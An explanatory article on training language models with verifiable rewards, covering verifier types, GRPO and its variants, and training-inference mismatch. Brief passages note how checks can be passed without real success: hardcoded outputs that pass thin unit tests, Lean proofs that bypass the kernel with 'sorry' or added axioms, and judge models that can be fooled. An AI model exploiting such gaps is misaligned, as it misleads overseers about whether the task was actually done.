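# Training language models to reason from verifier feedback alone

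## What the verifier checks and what people still supply

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a verifier judges each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that passed more likely. A verifier is any automatic procedure for judging attempts, such as a program that compares answers, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

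People still supply a good deal during this training, even though they neither write solutions for the model to copy nor grade its attempts by hand. What they supply depends on the verifier.

### The model and its attempts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A sampling program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. Using its terms, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call the language model a policy in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy, written π(y | x), gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. The reward is a number that scores the response. A complete response drawn from the policy is a rollout, and the rollouts for the same problem in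 one training step form a group. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning being discussed, whether it has only been pre-trained on large amounts of text or has also had further training.

A rollout usually contains a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the final answer, and writing it out affects the result. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on school arithmetic. The model solved 20.6% of problems with written steps, but only 5.2% when trained to output the answer alone.

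The pass rate, p, is the probability that one rollout on a given problem is correct. If the verifier gives 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for any other, the average reward on a problem is p, so an algorithm that maximizes reward raises pass rates. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k if the rollouts are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is correct on 50 of 200 rollouts, so its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@10 is about 0.94.

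*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting a measured pass rate into that formula gives estimates that are too low on average. The better estimator takes n samples, of which c pass, and computes 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all k-sized draws from the n samples that contain at least one success. For 50 passes in 200 samples, it gives 0.948, while the simple formula gives 0.944.

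### Four ways to supervise one algebra problem

For example, a model might make two attempts to solve the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, whose solution is x = 11. In attempt A, it expands the bracket to get 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 and then x = 11. In attempt B, it expands the bracket to get 3x − 2 = 2x + 5 and then x = 7.

| Supervision | The feedback on this problem | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | "3x − 6 = 2x + 5. Subtract 2x and add 6. So x = 11." | The model learns to reproduce the text token by token (supervised fine-tuning, SFT) |
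| Step labels | A: both lines right. B: first line wrong, second line follows from the first | Each step earns its own credit, often through a process reward model (PRM), a learned model that scores steps |
| Preference | A is better than B | The model, or a reward model trained on such comparisons, learns to rank A above B |
| Pass or fail | A: 1. B: 0 | Attempts like A become more likely, attempts like B less so |

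Step labels are process supervision, and a pass or fail is outcome supervision. A preference is looser than either because it only compares responses. Preferences are usually modeled with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. As Liu and colleagues point out, only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities. A person can prefer one wrong attempt to another, whereas a pass or fail judges each attempt against a fixed standard.

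The verifier can pass an attempt that contains errors. Suppose a third attempt begins with B's mistake, 3x − 2 = 2x + 5, and then makes another by writing x = 5 + 6 = 11 instead of x = 5 + 2 = 7. The two errors cancel, so the attempt passes.

The reference answer to this problem is 11, the known result without the reasoning that leads to it. The first row of the table holds a worked solution, which takes people much more writing. Most mathematical RLVR needs the reference answer but not the worked solution. Cobbe and colleagues paid for both when they built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems whose writers explained solutions of two to eight steps in their own words. A typical RLVR run on GSM8K takes the final number from each solution and ignores the rest.

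Worked solutions can still enter training through the prompt. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes RLVR on the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. Each prompt included eight worked examples to encourage the model to reason in steps, though the model was not trained to reproduce them.

### Matching a final answer

An answer matcher takes a response and a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. It finds the final answer in the response, puts it into a standard form, and compares it with the reference. For GSM8K, the program in *Tulu 3* took the last number in the response. For MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers include formulas, it searched for the answer using three patterns, because models often didn't follow the format given in the prompt. Switching from one fixed format to three patterns sometimes raised the reported MATH scores by up to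 10 points, with no change in the model.

A plain string match treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, so some matchers allow a numeric tolerance and others use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct rewrites of the reference answer.

The verifier checks only the final answer. People supply the problem, the reference answer and the rules for extracting the model's answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reference answers averaged 1 word in the GSM8K test set and 1.3 words in MATH. Such short answers are part of why research on RLVR began with these datasets, but they are not typical of the questions people set each other. In the school and university exam questions that Su and colleagues collected, only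 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that rules could check, and the figure was 45.4% across a wider range of subjects.

A rule can sometimes check a response without a reference answer. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts in *Tulu 3* included a constraint, such as a minimum number of words, and a small function for each type of constraint tested whether the response met it.

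### Using a model to judge equivalence

When the correct answer is a sentence or a paragraph, a second language model can judge whether the response matches it. In experiments by Su and colleagues, the judge received the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and output 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. They also tried a soft reward based on the judge's probabilities. If the judge outputs 0 with a probability of 0.6, the response receives a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.

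Two large models used as judges agreed closely on which responses matched the references. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 across university subjects. Agreement is weaker evidence of a judge's reliability than accuracy is, since two models can make the same mistake. The choice of judge also affected the trained model, which scored 62.7% in mathematics with a 72-billion-parameter judge and 58.8% with an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter judge.

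The reasoning again goes unchecked, because the judge sees only the last line. The judge can also be manipulated in ways that a string match cannot. People supply the questions and the reference answers, which can resemble worked solutions. In the mathematics data of Su and colleagues, the reference answers averaged between 34 and 54 words and often included explanations. The judge could use that reasoning, but the model being trained still received only a score.

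### Running unit tests

For a programming task, the verifier extracts the program from the response, runs it on a series of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Usually, a program must pass every test. For example, a task might ask for a function that solves any equation of the form ax + b = cx + d. One test would supply a = 3, b = −6, c = 2 and d = 5, with an expected output of 11.

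This example also shows the weakness of such checks, since a function that ignores its inputs and returns 11 would pass if that were the only test. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes more generally that these checks are only as good as the tests, apply only to code that runs, and don't measure qualities such as style. A program can therefore earn full reward even if it is unreadable or wrong on every input the tests don't cover.

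People provide the task description and the tests. The expected outputs in the tests serve as reference answers. Test writers often get these outputs by running a correct program. That program is a kind of worked solution, but training doesn't need it once the outputs exist.

### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check a proof line by line. Every expression in Lean has a type, roughly the category of thing it is. A mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has the right type. A small core program called the kernel does this check. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that this is appealing because trust in a proof depends on a short piece of code that people can audit.

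The kernel takes a formal statement and a candidate proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Unlike an answer matcher, it checks the whole argument, so it would reject a proof with the cancelling errors that got the third attempt past an answer check. It also doesn't need a reference proof, because it accepts any valid proof.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the right one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes four steps: someone poses a problem in ordinary language, a person or program translates it into Lean, a model produces a proof, and the kernel checks that proof. Only the last step gives certainty. Suppose the translator copies the equation above as 3(x − 2) = 3x + 5. No number satisfies that equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof that x = 11 and also a proof that x = 12. There is no general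 way to automate the comparison between a formal statement and its intended meaning, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* leaves that comparison to human experts.

*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a Lean archive for the Riemann hypothesis, notes that a file can bypass the kernel, for instance by adding a new axiom or by using "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A training system has to screen for such workarounds, or the model may learn to use them.

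If training requires only problem statements, a computer can produce them in bulk. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, did this for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. A language model translated about 1 million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations could be unfaithful without spoiling the training, because AlphaProof had to prove or disprove each statement, and a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement worth attempting.

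Before reinforcement learning, however, Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, a volunteer-maintained library of formal mathematics. The verifier can check proofs without these examples, but the network learned to write Lean from them.

Lean checks claims, so a problem that asks for a value has to be restated as a claim that includes the reference answer. For example, "solve for x" becomes "prove that x = 11". Problems that already begin with "prove that" don't need a reference answer.

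### Scoring a solution when nobody knows the best one

Some problems have no final answer to match because nobody knows the best solution. The standard example is planning the shortest delivery route through hundreds of cities. A verifier can still easily check a proposed route by confirming that it visits every city once and adding up the distances.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, built a training method called RiVER on 12 tasks of this kind from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, where entrants write programs that search for good solutions. For each task, the policy writes 16 programs, and the verifier runs them all on the same 10 hidden instances. A program fails the feasibility test on an instance if it crashes, runs out of time or breaks the task's rules. Otherwise, the contest's official evaluator scores it.

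Lin and colleagues give two reasons for not using these scores directly as rewards. First, the scale varies between instances, so an instance with scores in the thousands would affect the update far more than one with scores in the tens. Second, repeated variants of the same program distort the update. If one excellent program has a weight of 1 and eight variants of a mediocre program have a weight of 0.3 each, the mediocre approach gets 2.4 units of reinforcement in total, compared with 1 for the excellent one.

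RiVER therefore ranks the programs within each instance. The best receives 1, failures receive −1, and the others receive between 0.5 and −0.5 according to rank. A program's average over the ten instances is its advantage, which determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout, and by how much.

RiVER improved results on ordinary coding problems, which were not part of the training. Across two versions of LiveCodeBench and a set of USACO olympiad problems, all of which use exact tests, it raised the scores of two models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, by an average of 2.4 and 3.5 points respectively. Training Qwen3-8B on the raw scores barely changed its results on these benchmarks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the skill transfers because scores are carefully converted into rewards. Their figures for GLM-Z1-9B support this less clearly, since training on raw scores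 alone gained that model 4.1 points on one version of LiveCodeBench.

This training uses no reference answers or worked solutions, but people still supply the task description, the evaluator and a generator of test instances, and writing a good evaluator takes skill. The verifier doesn't measure how far the winning program is from the best possible one, so the best of 16 poor programs still gets the top reward. Both models could already reason well before RiVER began, scoring above 93% on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. The experiment is therefore evidence that a capable model can improve without reference answers, but not that a model can learn to reason from nothing.

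### Keeping the answer and dropping the verifier

Unlike RiVER, VeriFree needs a reference answer for every question but no verifier. Zhou, Liu and colleagues designed it for subjects such as law and chemistry, where rules for matching answers work badly and a judge model takes up memory and can be fooled (*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, 2025).

In the usual method, the model writes a chain of thought z and an answer y, and a verifier compares y with the reference answer y\*. In VeriFree, the model writes only the chain of thought. The training program then appends the reference answer and uses the probability that the model assigns to it, π(y\* | x, z), as the reward, where x is the problem. If the model is 80% likely to write the reference answer "11" after a chain of thought about the algebra problem, the reward is 0.8.

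VeriFree and training with a verifier have the same objective when exactly one string counts as correct. If the model has an 80% chance of giving the reference answer after a chain of thought, a verifier would give that chain a reward of 1 in 80% of samples and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.8. VeriFree computes this average directly instead of sampling answers, which makes the update less noisy. The update makes chains of thought with a high reward more likely. It also trains the model to output the reference answer after its reasoning, weighted by that answer's probability, so a chain pointing to the wrong answer has little influence. Earlier methods of this type gave every chain full weight in this training, which Zhou and colleagues suspect taught models to attach right answers to reasoning that did not support them.

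On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, a small Qwen3 base model rose from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with a specialist judge model as verifier. VeriFree is no longer equivalent to using a verifier when a correct answer can be written in several ways. If the reference answer is "8/5", a model that strongly favours the equally correct "1.6" gets little credit.

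RLPR, a similar method, uses the average probability of the tokens in the reference answer as its reward. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions this reward separated right responses from wrong ones with a score of about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and a model-based one 0.69.

Both methods fall just outside the strict definition of RLVR because no separate procedure judges the output. The label "verifier-free" is accurate but easily misread as "answer-free". Both methods need a reference answer to score, so they can't be used on tasks without one, such as the AtCoder contests.

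### Where the method and its name came from

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used the word "verifier" differently, for a second language model that estimated whether a solution was correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier on those labels. For each new problem, they generated 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest. They already checked final answers automatically, but they used the results to train the verifier, not to reward the model that wrote the solutions. They also noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

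Five months later, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the check to train the same model that did the reasoning. The method started with a large set of questions and reference answers and about ten worked examples. The model wrote a chain of thought for each question, and fine-tuning on the chains that ended in the right answer produced a better model for the next round. Questions the model got wrong contributed nothing, so progress eventually stalled. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for a chain of thought leading to it, and left the hint out of the training text. On a test of common-sense questions, a 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. They described the loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0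 for a wrong one.

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) came from *Tulu 3* in November 2024. *Tulu 3* used the standard method for training on human preferences, but replaced the learned reward model with a function that checked the answer and gave a reward of 10 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The paper described RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods such as STaR. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

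## How a pass or a fail changes the model

A verifier returns one number for each rollout, and the training algorithm converts that number into small changes to billions of parameters. The simplest way uses only supervised fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on the attempts that passed

STaR samples rollouts, fine-tunes the model on the ones that passed, and repeats. Depending on the details, this loop is also called rejection sampling, expert iteration or self-training. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) presents another version, ReST-EM, as a case of expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. ReST-EM alternates between generating solutions with a frozen copy of the model and fine-tuning on the ones that pass. Because the copy stays frozen for a whole round, generation and training can run as separate jobs, which makes the method easier to use with large models.

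The model must already succeed some of the time. Zelikman and colleagues could not get STaR started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic.

Failed rollouts never reach the training data. Suppose a model solves 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 in two of eight attempts, and the other six expand the bracket to 3x − 2. Fine-tuning on the two successes never directly penalizes that mistake. Its probability falls only because next-token probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of the right token lowers the others. Fine-tuning also reinforces everything else in the two successes, including phrases that appear just as often in the failures and have no effect on the answer.

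Even so, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that one version of the loop, RAFT, matched or outperformed PPO, a more complex reinforcement learning algorithm. The mathematics of the pass rate helps explain why discarding failed attempts can reduce performance so little.

### The gradient of the pass rate

With rewards of 1 and 0, the pass rate p is the sum of π(y | x) R(y) over all possible responses y, where R(y) is the reward. The gradient of p, written ∇p, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises p fastest. The verdict on a given response does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

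∇p = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x)

By the rules of calculus, ∇π equals π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over rollouts, written E:

∇p = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The policy gradient is an average over all possible responses. There are too many to list, so a program samples a few and averages over those, as *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) describes for pass-or-fail rewards. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes response y more likely, and it is the sum of one such term for each token.

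Let g₊ be the average of ∇log π over correct rollouts and g₋ the average over wrong ones. Correct rollouts make up a share p of the total and wrong ones earn nothing, so ∇p = p g₊. The average over all rollouts, p g₊ + (1 − p) g₋, is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. Subtracting p times this zero from p g₊ gives:

∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋)

The difference g₊ − g₋ points towards whatever correct attempts do more often than wrong ones, and anything equally common in both cancels out. The factor p reflects how often there is a success to learn from, and 1 − p reflects how often there is a failure to compare it with. The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the model is right half the time, and falls to about 0.01 when the pass rate is 1% or 99%.

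Since p g₊ and p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋) are equal, failures would add nothing if the program could draw unlimited rollouts from the current model. With only eight or sixteen rollouts, the two formulas give different estimates, and using the failures helps reduce the noise.

### Subtracting a baseline

The usual way to make failed rollouts affect the update is to subtract a baseline b from every reward and weight each rollout by R − b, its advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the token whose probability the update adjusts. The proof uses the average described above, which is zero and stays zero when multiplied by b.

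Suppose the model has a pass rate of 0.9. Without a baseline, nine rollouts in ten raise the probability of their own text with a weight of 1, and the useful signal is a small difference between these large updates. With a baseline of b = 0.9, each success has a weight of only 0.1 and each failure a weight of −0.9, so a failure, which is rarer and more informative, is weighted nine times as heavily as a success.

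The average reward of the group is a convenient baseline, but it includes the rollout's own reward, which makes the average update slightly too small without changing its direction. For a group of G rollouts, the average update is 1 − 1/G times its correct size, or 7/8 for a group of eight (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*).

### GRPO on a group of eight rollouts

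Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group baseline from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with 64 rollouts per question and a learned reward model, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. Later work kept the algorithm but replaced the reward model with a verifier.

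GRPO computes the advantage of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

with both statistics taken over the group. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. In general, as *SPPO* (2026) shows, a pass earns √((1 − p)/p) and a fail −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that passed. Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54. The choice of reward values makes no difference: 1 and 0, 1 and −1, or 10 and 0 all produce the same advantages.

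The advantages in a group add up to zero (two successes at +1.73 and six failures at −0.58, allowing for rounding). If all eight rollouts begin with the same word, their effects on that word's probability cancel, apart from an effect of response length described below. Fine-tuning on the two successes alone would have made that word more likely.

Every token in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. If a correct solution includes a useless calculation, that calculation also gets +1.73. If an attempt reaches the right answer because two errors cancel, both errors get +1.73. If a wrong attempt makes nine sound steps and an error on the tenth, all ten get −0.58. GRPO can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a single rollout, so it relies on averaging over many rollouts, in which sound steps should appear more often among the successes. Labels on individual steps would show directly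 which ones are sound.

The averaging can work badly when right and wrong attempts share most of their steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalizing wrong responses can hold down the probability of correct ones. The tokens in the wrong responses that caused this often matched key reasoning steps in the correct ones, and penalizing those tokens less improved results on new mathematics problems.

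### Clipping, the KL penalty and the missing value model

Generating rollouts is slow, so a training program often makes several updates from one batch. In *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, each batch held 16 responses to each of 512 problems and supplied 16 updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. GRPO therefore computes a ratio w for each token, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The full objective, averaged over problems, is

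(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min[wᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β KL

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i and t runs over those tokens. The clip function forces the ratio into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. When ε is 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token in a failed rollout stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The minimum keeps the correction in force for tokens that have moved the wrong way. GRPO took this device from PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm for training on human preferences.

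The last term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model. The coefficient β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The penalty matters when the reward comes from a learned model, because such a model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier removes this concern, so training can drop the penalty and save the memory and computation that the reference model needs. Their argument depends on how accurate the verifier is. *DAPO* also drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point.

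PPO needs another large network, a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response and so provides a baseline for each token. In principle, this assigns credit more precisely than GRPO's single number, since a fall in the predicted reward would show where an attempt went wrong. But *DeepSeekMath* points out that the value model is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. GRPO uses the group average as the baseline instead, which needs no extra network but requires several rollouts of every problem.

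### What the variants of GRPO repair

Dr. GRPO, the method in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removes two divisions from GRPO, one of which is by response length. With that division, a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token in the example above, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of that, so training favors longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in five popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, removing both divisions made wrong answers substantially shorter without harming accuracy. This result shows that responses can grow during training partly because of how the loss is calculated, though researchers had often read the growth as a sign that a model was learning to reflect.

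GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes how much each problem counts. *MulFeRL* (2026) shows that, before any clipping, GRPO's update is the same difference between correct and wrong rollouts that appears in ∇p, multiplied by about √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p). A problem with a 1% pass rate therefore gets about 20% of the weight of a problem at 50%, instead of 4%. For large groups, this amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Liu and colleagues call this weighting a bias, and it is one if the goal is the highest average pass rate. Someone who wants more effort spent on very hard problems might prefer it.

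*DAPO* addresses a different problem, which is that clipping holds back unlikely tokens. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. It also averages the loss over all tokens in the group, so each response counts in proportion to its length, and it penalizes overlong responses less harshly. Finally, it replaces groups in which every response got the same result, because their advantages are all zero. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 30% with plain GRPO and 50% with all the changes. Replacing the uninformative groups came last and brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, though the size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes.

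Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response. It divides the probability of the response under the current model by its probability under the old one, then takes the |y|-th root, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response, to keep the ratio in a stable range. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a ratio based on a single sampled token mostly adds noise, which builds up over long responses. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts that processed a given response changed after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster from the same amount of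 computation. It also trained this model without recording and replaying the choice of experts, which GRPO needed to converge properly.

The Chinese company MiniMax developed CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization). *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that words such as "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, were rare in the base model's output. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update, so clipping excluded them from the remaining updates on that batch. CISPO limits the ratio itself and uses it as a fixed weight, so every token continues to contribute. For example, a token whose probability has tripled, which GRPO would exclude, still counts with the maximum weight. On AIME 2024, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half as many training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax kept using CISPO for its next family of models.

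These results can't be used to rank the methods, because each method's developers ran their own comparison, usually on one or two Qwen models, and the baselines differ. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* attributes most of GRPO's advantage over simpler methods to its making no update from groups with identical results, and little to reward scaling.

### Learning from failures only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. One version learned only from correct rollouts, and another learned only from wrong ones, by making them less likely.

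| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

The model that never trained on a correct solution came within a point of PPO. Training on correct rollouts alone also raised pass@1 but made the model's solutions somewhat less varied, as reflected in its lower pass@256.

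A penalty for a wrong token can make the right one more likely. Suppose that after "3x −" the model gives the right token, "6", a probability of 0.6, "2" a probability of 0.3, and all other tokens 0.1 in total. It samples "2" and the attempt fails. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the raw score for "2" then changes in proportion to −0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = −0.21. The scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their own probabilities: "6" by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the rest by 0.03 in total. The right token gains most because the model already gave it the highest probability. If the model instead samples "6" and passes, the score for "6" rises by 0.24 and the scores of all other tokens fall, including any that would also have led to a correct solution.

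This mechanism depends on the model already giving good alternatives a reasonable probability. If the correct token, "6", had a probability of 0.001, a penalty on "2" would mostly raise the probability of other wrong tokens. The base model in the experiment solved 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, so it almost always had a good alternative. The results also vary by test. On AIME 2025, training on correct rollouts alone gave the highest pass@1, at 11.6%, compared with 10.0% for wrong rollouts alone.

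Training on failures appears less useful for another model. In experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-instruct, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* found the largest gain when training left out problems on which every rollout failed. This may be because Llama models have had less mathematical training than Qwen2.5-Math, and penalizing a response helps less when the model has few good alternatives to it.

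Some failures are also more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which near misses gave a much stronger signal than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Near misses also contain more correct steps than other failures, so a uniform penalty on every token discourages the most correct reasoning there.

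A model can learn safely from failed responses only when they are newly sampled. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, using a fixed set of old responses. Training was stable with rewards of 1 and 0 but not when any rewards were negative. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so repeated penalties on the same response can keep lowering its log probability indefinitely. When responses are newly sampled, one that has become unlikely stops appearing, so it is no longer penalized.

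### When the samples come from a different copy of the model

In most large training runs, rollouts are always at least slightly out of date. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories as mainly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. A program called the sampler generates rollouts quickly, and another called the trainer computes the updates. Both are supposed to hold the same model, but their copies differ for two reasons.

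A long rollout may contain text from several successive versions of the model, because the trainer keeps updating the model while the rollout is running. Some software tasks take minutes and others take hours or days, so expensive processors would sit idle if the trainer waited for the slowest rollout.

Rounding can also make the sampler and the trainer assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Marek and Ryabinin note that in one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. During the training of *MiniMax-M1*, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was only about 0.9, and the reward did not grow. Using 32-bit precision in the output layer raised the correlation to about 0.99 and fixed the problem. *Diagnosing Training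 Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the cause directly by building VeXact, a system in which the sampler and the trainer agree. Comparisons with VeXact showed that mismatch alone can destabilize training under a wide range of settings.

Importance weighting is the standard correction when the sampler and the trainer's model give responses different probabilities. If the sampler draws a response y with probability q(y) and the trainer's model would draw it with probability p(y), multiplying each rollout's contribution by p(y)/q(y) restores the correct average. A response counts double, for example, if the sampler produces it half as often as the trainer's model would. The correction is exact if the sampler can produce every response that the trainer's model can.

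The weight p(y)/q(y) can vary widely for long rollouts because it is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the token ratios are independent, average 1 and typically differ from 1 by about 3%, which gives each a variance of 0.001. The average squared weight of a rollout with T tokens is then 1.001^T. For 100 tokens this is 1.1, which is harmless. For 10,000 tokens it is about 22,000, so a few rollouts with very large weights dominate the update. A batch of 8,192 such rollouts would carry less information than a single rollout drawn from p.

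Most training systems therefore weight each token separately and limit the weights. Truncated importance sampling caps large ratios, and masked importance sampling discards tokens whose ratios are too extreme. Both reduce the noise but bring back some of the error that the weights were meant to remove. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) measures the mismatch in log-odds, the logarithm of a token's probability divided by the combined probability of all the alternatives. On that scale, the mismatch varies by about the same amount however confident the model is in the token, so one fixed limit can serve for all tokens. The equivalent cap on the ratio becomes tighter as confidence rises. GSPO's root likewise keeps the ratio for a long response under control but no longer gives the exact weight.

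Researchers still disagree about how well these corrections work. In the comparisons with VeXact, carefully chosen combinations came close to training without any mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncation and masking sometimes only delayed the collapse, and recommends changing the learning-rate schedule instead. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) uses an objective designed for rollouts from another policy instead of correcting GRPO. Engineers can also reduce the mismatch at its source. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as matching the low-level code of the two programs and replaying the sampler's choice of experts during training.

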